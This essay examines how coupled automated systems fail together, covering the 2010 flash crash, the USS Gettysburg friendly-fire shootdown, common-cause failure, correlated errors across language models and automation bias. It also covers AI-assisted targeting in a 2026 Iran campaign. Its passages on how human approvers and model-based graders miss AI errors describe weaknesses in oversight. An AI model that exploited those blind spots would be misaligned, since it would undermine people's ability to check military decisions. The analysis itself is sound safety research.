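The most direct remedy is to attach to every report a list of the sensors that contributed to it. This works if every relay keeps the list intact, but the bookkeeping grows with the network and uses link capacity. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, a review of the field, notes that the best-performing estimators require complete information about how the errors in different estimates are related, which cannot always be tracked.

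Designers can also have units exchange raw measurements instead of finished tracks, so that each unit computes its own tracks and counts each measurement only once. *Detection Systems Information Fusion* (Bath, Boswell and colleagues, 2005) discusses the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, which shares sensor measurements among all its participants. Sharing measurements puts a heavier load on the radio links. Alternatively, designers can arrange the network as a tree, with only one path between any two units. The node at each junction can then record what it has sent and subtract it from what comes back. However, armed forces expect to lose junctions and therefore want spare paths. A tree has none, so losing one junction cuts off everything beyond it.

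Covariance intersection can combine reports whose origins are unknown. A covariance describes how large an estimate's error is likely to be in each direction. Ordinary fusion assumes independent errors and adds the inverses of the two covariances, so every report increases the calculated precision. Covariance intersection instead takes a weighted average of the inverses, with weights that add up to one. If the same report arrives twice, averaging it with itself gives the same report, so the calculated precision doesn't change.

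When reports really are independent, covariance intersection understates the accuracy of the combined track. Suppose one radar locates an aircraft to within 20 meters north to south but only 200 meters east to west, while a second radar, looking from the side, has the opposite pattern. If their errors are independent, ordinary fusion correctly gives about 20 meters in both directions, while covariance intersection with equal weights gives 28 meters. A battery that needs a track accurate to 25 meters before it may fire would then hold fire even though the radar data justify the shot, which would give its users a reason to switch covariance intersection off.

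*Inverse Covariance Intersection*, by Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck, similarly describes a choice between fusion that needs information too hard to maintain and fusion that discards too much information. It proposes inverse covariance intersection as a less conservative alternative. Either approach avoids understating the uncertainty when a report is repeated, but each repetition can still pull the estimated position toward the reported one.

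These methods also apply only to numbers. A language-model decision aid reads prose, where circular reporting is harder to catch because no field records a claim's origin and the wording can change. For example, the aid writes that an aircraft is probably hostile, a staff officer rewords the sentence in an intelligence summary, and the next morning the aid treats the summary as a new source.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

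The best-documented failure of interacting automated systems occurred in financial markets. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US stock indexes that were already down more than 4 percent fell a further 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the investigation by staff at two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

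The fall began in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled the markets all day. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, outstanding buy orders for E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. A market with plenty of such orders is called liquid because sellers can find buyers without pushing the price down much.

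At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program targeted 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume. According to the regulators, it ignored price and time. The company had sold at least that many contracts in a day once before, using a mix of manual trading and programs that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 had taken more than five hours. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

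High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second and hold very little for long, probably bought the first contracts. They built up a combined holding of about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 of these between 2:41 and 2:44. In those three minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, most of which canceled out. The rising volume made the program sell faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. The program's designers had used volume as a sign that the market could take more, but the traders were now producing volume without taking on more contracts. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post from the day of the regulators' report, identifies this as the loop behind the crash.

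If each contract the program sells leads to v contracts of trading in the next minute, its 9 percent rule makes it sell 0.09 × v more. Selling runs away when this loop gain exceeds 1, which happens when v is above about 11. Ordinarily a contract might change hands a few times before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. But in 14 seconds just after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. This trading does not prove that the gain exceeded 1, since much of it had nothing to do with the program, but it shows how far volume exceeded real demand.

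The price of E-minis fell by about 3 percent in the four minutes from 2:41, and by another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds as the waiting buy orders dwindled to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. Arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap E-minis and simultaneously sold shares or SPY, a fund that follows the same index. These trades normally keep prices in line, but here they spread the fall to the stock market, and SPY dropped by more than 6 percent.

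At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, the safeguard acts when a cascade of orders would move the E-mini's price more than six index points. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but none are carried out, and an auction then sets the new opening price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The sell program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall, sold the remaining 40,000 or so by 2:51 as the market rose.

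A second crisis followed in individual stocks. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to pause trading after a sudden price move until a person had reviewed it. The fall in the indexes set off many of these pauses at once. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been some catastrophe they didn't yet know about. Some firms returned with worse prices and a significant number withdrew altogether, so the pauses that protected each firm together removed buyers from the market.

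Orders to sell at whatever price was available still arrived. In some stocks the only remaining bids were stub quotes, placeholder prices that a firm posts to meet its duty to quote and never expects anyone to use. Accenture's shares went from about $40 to one cent and back within four minutes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from where they had started, and the exchanges canceled those trades that evening. But more than 98 percent of all shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 percent of their earlier price.

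### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues, some of whom had worked at the CFTC, had access to the exchange's audit trail for the E-mini from May 3 to May 6. The trail listed the buyer's and seller's accounts, price, quantity and time to the second for every transaction. More than 15,000 accounts had traded. With these records, the researchers could check whether the fastest traders had behaved unusually during the crash.

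The researchers classified these traders by their behavior on the three days before May 6, so that their behavior that day would not affect the classification. An account counted as an intermediary if it bought and sold throughout the day and its closing position averaged no more than 5 percent of its daily volume, with a much tighter limit on how much its position varied from minute to minute. They labeled the 16 busiest of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the others, of which 189 were active on an average day, Market Makers. The High Frequency Traders accounted for 34 percent of all trading on the earlier days and 29 percent on May 6.

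The researchers then measured how each group's holdings changed each second in relation to price changes in that second and the previous 20. During the fall, this relationship changed for the Market Makers, but for the High Frequency Traders it was statistically indistinguishable from that of the previous three days. The High Frequency Traders also kept to their usual limits, with combined holdings that never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, compared with the 75,000 in the sale.

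High-frequency traders can deepen a fall in prices without changing how they trade. On ordinary days, they account for about 34 percent of the selling that fills waiting buy orders, but their share rises to 55 percent in the last 100 contracts before the price drops a step. They quickly fill the remaining buy orders at the old price, then trade at the new one. The effect mostly cancels out when prices move up and down in small steps, but it speeds up the fall when nearly everyone is selling. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse.

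The finding is limited because the fall lasted only 13 and a half minutes, and a test that detects no change does not prove that there was none. Still, it is unusually direct evidence of a problem that matters for any system of systems. Someone monitoring these 16 accounts for abnormal behavior, using the previous three days as the baseline, would probably have raised no alarm while the accounts took part in the market's failure.

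### Disputes over the cause

The regulators' account drew immediate objections, first from CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. CME pointed out that the fund's sales made up less than 5 percent of the total in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline, and that the fund sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. The fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, had made a similar defense, saying in a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily.

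Both had an interest in the answer, but their figures agree with the regulators'. The disagreement is about what to measure. Most of the volume came from traders passing contracts back and forth, so a small share of volume can be a large share of the selling that buyers must ultimately absorb. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while investors buying to hold bought about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. If everyone else had acted the same way without it, long-term buying would have slightly exceeded long-term selling.

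CME Group's 5 percent figure weakens the simplest account of the feedback, because a program that sold 9 percent of the volume at every moment would have had a larger share. Either some of its orders were not finding buyers, or volume was rising too fast for a rule based on the previous minute's trading to keep up. In the final minutes, then, the hot-potato trading was growing faster than the selling by the program that had helped set it off.

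Eric Hunsader of the market-data firm Nanex blamed one of the fast traders. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, he says that a single trader bought about 3,000 of the fund's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds, breaking through ten levels of buy orders. He says the resulting burst of price updates overwhelmed the systems that processed them. In *Mixed signals on 6 May*, an article in a trading-industry publication, he also says that the fund's program did take price into account. If so, the regulators had misdescribed the program they held most responsible. Waddell & Reed did not publicly resolve the question at the time.

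Five years later the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of spoofing. Sarao had used software to place very large sell orders a few steps away from the current price and keep moving them so that they would not be filled, which was meant to make other traders believe that a wave of selling was coming. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell side of the E-mini market on May 6 before Sarao canceled them at 2:40 Eastern time. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance between sellers and buyers. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that Sarao was sentenced to one year of home detention after helping the authorities identify other market cheats.

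Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, doubt that Sarao's spoofing caused the crash. They studied every order in the market, including unfilled ones, to the millisecond. Across 34 sample days, adding 2,400 sell orders at the price levels he used was followed by a price change of at most 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the crash. They concede that nobody can now rule out that some trading programs were watching for such orders and left the market because of them. Their own analysis and simulation support the regulators' explanation that a large, badly executed sale in an already nervous market caused the crash.

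Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on the connections between markets. Menkveld (2017) explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in one market with buyers in all the others. If arbitrage stops, the seller can reach only the buyers in the same market. The two found that prices of the same securities drifted apart between trading venues shortly before the crash, which suggests that arbitrage had stopped. They estimate that this happened at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause. On this view the fund was also a victim. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that trading in the disconnected market cost it an estimated $98.6 million to $229.8 million.

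This fits the regulators' account better than it first appears to. Arbitrage spread the fall to the stock market until about 2:44, then broke down, leaving the E-mini without outside buyers when they were most needed. The arbitrage links between the two markets both spread the disturbance and provided the capacity to absorb it.

Even the effect of the five-second pause is disputed. The regulators and CME Group credit it with stopping the fall, and the timing fits. But Aldrich and colleagues found that for several minutes after the pause, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange did not follow price changes in the E-mini as they normally did, and that some reports of SPY trades had been increasingly delayed since about the time the crash began. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds, the point at which the rules required those trades to be labeled as late, and the recovery began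 immediately afterward. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the regulators did not consider data delays a primary cause.

CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton said in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The large sale into a thinning market is the best-supported trigger, and there is also good evidence that high-frequency trading amplified the crash. How much each contributed will probably stay unknown, because no one can rerun the day without the sale, and the firms' trading programs are secret.

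### From markets to military networks

In both markets and military networks, separate owners build and test automated systems that then act on one another's outputs, often under rules the other owners have never seen. Three specific features of the crash also have close military counterparts.

The sell program used trading volume as an indirect measure of liquidity, which worked well enough until the other systems began generating large amounts of volume. The number of reports that agree on a track's identity is a similarly indirect measure of whether the identification is correct. It becomes unreliable once the network starts repeating reports, because the agreement no longer comes from separate sensors.

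Fast traders and missile batteries also both have limited capacity, and tests of individual components seldom approach the whole system's limit. The traders would hold about 4,000 contracts in total, however many arrived. A battery has a fixed number of missiles and can guide only so many at once. If several batteries hand targets to one another when they reach capacity, messages will multiply but no more interceptors will become available.

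Military systems have protections comparable to the firms' automatic pauses, such as dropping to a simpler mode when data looks unreliable. A jammed link or a burst of false tracks could trigger many of these protections at once, and each unit that withdrew would leave more work for the rest.

Other differences favor the military. Thousands of anonymous accounts trade E-minis, while an air-defense network has perhaps dozens of units with known identities, shared training and a common command. Its commanders can order changes to a rule that causes problems, at least within their authority. Its feedback loops are also often slower, because a radar may need seconds to complete a rotation and a person may have to approve each engagement.

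But markets have a source of recovery that military networks lack. When a sound share falls to a few cents, anyone who notices can make money by buying it, which pushes the price back up. Nobody profits from correcting a false track, so the correction has to come from a new sensor reading or from an operator with the time and authority to object. Armed forces also have much less data to learn from. Kirilenko and colleagues could compare the crash with three ordinary days of complete records, but wars are rare, and the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 had no working data recorder. An enemy also has far stronger reasons than Sarao had to feed the network false signals, and if the enemy's systems are automated too, a feedback loop can run through both sides' systems.

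The five-second trading pause applies least well to combat. The exchange could stop all trading at once, and the contracts were unaffected during the pause. A commander can order a whole network to hold fire, but the attackers keep coming, and the aircraft in the hypothetical chain flies another 1.25 kilometers in five seconds. The exchanges could also cancel the worst trades after the market closed, while a battery that fires at a friendly aircraft has at most the interceptor's flight time to abort the shot.

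## Faults that combine and checks that are not independent

Separate faults can do serious damage, even without a feedback loop to amplify them, if they are present at the same time and each one disables a safeguard against the others. In one such case, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea on December 22, 2024. The US Navy released its investigation in December 2025.

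### The USS Gettysburg

The cruiser Gettysburg ran air defense for the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The crew in its combat information center, who tracked what was in the air and directed the ship's weapons, had to distinguish the carrier's jets from the drones and missiles that Houthi forces in Yemen were firing at the group. They had little practice doing this with the Truman's aircraft. The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Before the deployment, a shortage of refueling ships had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

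The ship's equipment had been failing for weeks. Its Link 16 data link dropped out repeatedly. Its IFF system sometimes showed old replies, failed to show replies in Mode 5 (the encrypted successor to the Mode 4 used in 2003), or could not match replies to tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, the Navy's sensor-sharing network. Air Force Times reports that the strike group left these IFF faults essentially unaddressed.

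On the evening of December 21, the Truman launched strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. GMT. The Gettysburg had not taken part in the planning, and some of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return. Link 16 went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern. The group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

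As the jets came back to land, a new watch team took over in the combat information center without knowing that the IFF system was malfunctioning, The Washington Times (2025) reports. The crew had reduced the main air-search radar's coverage because the ship's helicopter was landing, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. The E-2D radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar. Sailors on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The returning jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the team took them for cruise missiles.

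Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT, the Gettysburg fired two missiles. The first destroyed an F/A-18F just after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18F, whose crew was about to eject. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

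The Navy mostly blamed people. Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. They also found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, but not the equipment.

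The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed. That is hard to reconcile with the passages TWZ quotes from the investigation, which cite the deficient IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the captain's decision. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem existed "across the board", not just on cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting flaws in Aegis, the combat system that links the radars, computers and missiles on these ships.

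Chronic faults make coincidences like that night's much more common. Suppose five conditions must occur together to produce a shootdown, and each is present one hour in ten, independently of the others. All five coincide in one hour out of 100,000, or about once in 11 years. If the crew tolerates two of the faults until each is present half the time, all five coincide once in 4,000 hours, or every five and a half months. If 30 ships have the same two chronic faults, this happens on one of them about every six days. The Navy has had more than 30 surface warships in these operations. Most such hours would pass harmlessly, because no friendly jet would be approaching in the middle of an attack. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, acknowledged a failure to assess the total risk that had accumulated in the strike group.

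### Several identifications through one program

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, offered a more specific explanation before the Navy released its report. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Eyer writes that the ship could recognize a friendly jet by its reply to a Mode 5 query, its own report of its position and identity over Link 16, or its radar emissions. But according to Eyer, all three kinds of information passed through one Aegis program, Command and Decision, and were liable to get stuck there. He says the Navy's engineers delivered the program with these faults without telling the crew.

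According to Eyer, one operator did receive a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. The crew then reduced radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the radar found the jet again, an operator labeled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. Aegis will not fire at a target that has given a valid Mode 5 reply, so a missing reply also removed the last automatic safeguard.

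The rules in force also increased the risk of a mistaken shot. Eyer explains that escorts under attack must shoot down anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Any missing information about an aircraft, including a lost message, therefore makes a shot more likely.

Eyer's account relies on unnamed sources and is not a Navy finding. The investigation supports parts of it, including the Mode 5 display fault and a problem with the Link 16 position reports. The Navy redacted much of the report, so whether one program blocked all three kinds of message remains unconfirmed.

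The published accounts describe conventional automation and human error, not a machine-learning failure. They still bear on AI because an AI model in that room would have received the same faulty tracks. Suppose the decision aid in the invented air-defense chain receives data showing that an unknown object is closing on the carrier during a missile attack and has not answered IFF. It would reasonably rank the object as a serious threat and could explain why clearly. An officer might take that explanation as confirmation, although the aid had no information that wasn't already on the screen. It is still unknown whether anything similar happened in the Kuwaiti shootdowns of March 2026.

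### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such events in *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that systems with two properties will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The first property is complex interactions, which means that parts affect one another in ways the operators did not plan for and cannot readily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can stop to work out what is happening. When a system has both, small failures combine faster than the operators can understand them. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

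The Gettysburg had both properties. Landing a helicopter and identifying a jet are jobs for different sailors, but the radar connected the two jobs. A cruise missile flying at 270 meters per second covers its last 20 kilometers in about 74 seconds, so a crew that thinks it sees one cannot wait long for better information.

Studies of aircraft carriers also raise a serious objection to the theory. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied US carriers in the 1980s and described their flight operations in a 1987 article. Flight decks are crowded, complex and tightly coupled, yet crews run them with remarkably few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping duties and a rule that even the lowest-ranking sailors on deck must halt operations if they see a danger. If organization can make such a system safe, accidents are less inevitable than Perrow claimed.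 His theory also doesn't predict how often accidents should happen, so neither a safe decade nor a disaster can refute it.

The Navy's findings mostly favor the objection. Some of the crew knew about the faults, and investigators judged the shootdown preventable. They found a lack of "forceful backup," the habit of speaking up and insisting until somebody acts, which is much like the flight-deck rule. Eyer writes that someone did announce on the air-defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but not persistently enough to get a response. Perrow's theory is more useful for explaining why that habit mattered so much. With seconds left and several systems wrong at once, only someone who already knew the jet was friendly could have stopped the shot. Sailors learn to trust and interrupt one another by working together, and the cruiser and the carrier had spent most of the previous weeks apart.

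### What a shared cause does to three checks

Designers often add checks on the assumption that one will catch what another misses. Suppose that a classifier, a decision aid and a human commander each fail to catch 1 percent of wrong hostile labels. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same wrong label with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million.

Now suppose that 10 percent of each check's misses come from a cause that affects all three, such as a missing IFF reply. This is a common-cause failure, the failure of several parts together because they share a cause, such as the same data, code or training. The shared cause defeats all three checks with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining 0.9 percent of misses are still independent, so the total is

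0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0010007,

or about one in a thousand. If the network wrongly labels 1,000 friendly aircraft during a campaign, independent checks would probably stop every shot, but these checks would let through one on average.

Nuclear safety engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model, after the letter they use for the shared fraction. The table extends it to other numbers of checks.

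| Number of checks, each missing 1% | No shared misses | 1% of misses shared | 10% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

When 10 percent of misses are shared, a second check provides nearly all the reduction in joint misses that adding checks can achieve. Better components may not help either. If every owner halves the misses peculiar to its own check, each component test shows the miss rate falling from 1 percent to 0.55 percent, but the chance that all three checks miss together is still about one in a thousand because the shared cause remains.

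When each owner tests its check separately, it learns how often that check misses an object, but not how often the other checks miss the same one. To measure this shared fraction, testers have to run all the checks on the same cases and count how often they fail together.

### Programs and models that make the same mistakes

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that counted joint failures in this way. Safety engineers at the time hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make different mistakes, so that the versions could vote on the correct output. To test this, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

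Every version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on one million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some inputs were harder than others, and programmers who had never spoken to one another mishandled the same special cases.

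The experiment used student programmers and one small problem, so it does not give a failure rate for military software. Voting was still useful, because three versions together were on average more reliable than one. But the results contradicted the assumption that engineers could multiply the versions' separate failure rates to get the chance of them failing together.

Language models have more in common than those students did, because their developers draw on much of the same public text and use similar training methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. One of their datasets held the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Models choosing a wrong option at random would agree a third of the time, but the average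 pair agreed 60 percent of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. An armed force that buys the best model from each of two vendors may therefore get less independence than it would from two less accurate models. Vendors' names are also an unreliable guide to independence. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) had already used patterns of wrong answers to sort models into related groups. A buyer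 could use the same method to check whether two products are as separate as they look.

The problem extends to testing, because many developers use one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, and marked their mistakes correct when it shared them. Testers who grade a decision aid's reasoning with a similar model will tend to miss the errors that matter most for the calculation above.

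More recent evidence comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. If 15 models made independent errors, a majority would be right more than 98 percent of the time even if each model were right only 75 percent of the time.

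At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so all 15 were wrong on 1.6 percent. Even if every model had been wrong 40 percent of the time, all 15 would have failed together on only about one question in a million if their errors were independent. Some questions may have had faulty answer keys, which would also make the models appear to fail together, but a great many keys would have to be faulty to explain the whole gap.

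None of these studies tested models on radar tracks or threat reports. Kim and colleagues' main figure measures whether two wrong answers match, not how often two models fail on the same question. That distinction disappears when the only choices are friendly and hostile, because two models that are both wrong about an aircraft must give the same answer, and officers comparing them would see agreement.

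### The human approver

Most armed forces plan to have a person approve what an AI system recommends. In the calculation above, that person is another check. But experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, suggest that whether a person misses a fault depends heavily on whether the machine missed it.

In an early experiment, published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the instruments contradicted it and the students knew the instruments were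 reliable.

Professionals also tend to follow wrong suggestions from AI. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported on 27 radiologists who rated mammograms while seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. An approver who performed like the inexperienced group would stop about 20 of every 100 wrong recommendations, and one who performed like the most experienced group would stop 46.

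Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to air defense, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI tended somewhat to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance leveled off among those who knew more. A brief introduction to a new decision aid might therefore make an officer worse at checking it.

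Neither the students nor the radiologists were under fire, and the size of the effect surely varies with the task, the training and the time available. Unlike many military approvers, though, they had evidence that did not come from the aid. The students could read their instruments, and the radiologists could look at the mammogram. On the Gettysburg, the new watch team's screens depended on the faulty IFF and links. If every display repeats the same error, a commander cannot catch it just by being skeptical of each recommendation.

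### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran campaign

The US military used AI on a large scale to find and plan targets in the war against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. The main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to attack it.

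Accounts differ on how much the language model inside Maven did. Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not directly create targets.

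CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels that Maven's AI puts on images, and that the software makes this check quick. Speed is a large part of the appeal because analysts cannot look at all the imagery that satellites collect, but it also limits how closely an approver can examine each target. If 1,000 targets arrived evenly over 24 hours and ten teams shared them, each team would have about 14 minutes per target. The actual time per target is unknown, and planners may have examined many fixed sites long before the war. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions.

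The dispute over AI's role centers on a missile strike that hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab on the first day of the war. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Bloomberg investigation summarized in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The school's site once belonged to a neighboring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which fenced it off and converted it, according to an Associated Press assessment carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, dates the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016.

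An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which still listed the building as part of the base. According to Just Security, officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly produced the coordinates from the old data without checking it against current images.

Early accounts played down the role of AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI to identify the school as a target.

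In September, US media reported that Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI as one of several contributing causes of the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. Erfan's headline, which says the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, goes further than the findings the article describes. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the reporting, adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the underlying intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

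These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People failed to update a database and to check a target, and some may have been less careful because they thought software was doing the checking. Nothing published so far establishes that an AI model selected the school, or that officers would have caught the error without Maven. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold them until after the November midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026). The public account of the causes therefore still rests largely on unnamed officials.

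If Central Command's staff and Palantir have both described their expectations accurately, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not consider its job to provide. Testing Maven against Palantir's specification would not have revealed this gap. Another human approval might not have helped either. Semafor points out that reviewers who had only the old information, and did not compare recent satellite images with earlier ones, would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The recent images and the analyst's 2019 note could have corrected the error because neither came from the outdated database.

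## What experiments with interacting AI models show

Researchers who study language models can run a model alone, connect several copies of it, and repeat the same task dozens of times. This comes close to rerunning an accident with one system removed, which accident investigators cannot do. Most of these experiments use agents that exchange messages in ordinary English, and few involve sensors or weapons.

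### A preference that no single agent had

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent could see the results of its last five interactions but did not know that it belonged to a group. The researchers ran the experiment up to 40 times with each of four models (three versions of Meta's Llama, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Groups of all four settled on a shared letter, in most cases by about the fifteenth round.

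The researchers then cut the list to two letters, Q and M. In 5,000 to 10,000 trials per model, agents with an empty memory showed no statistically significant preference, yet the groups favored one letter over the other.

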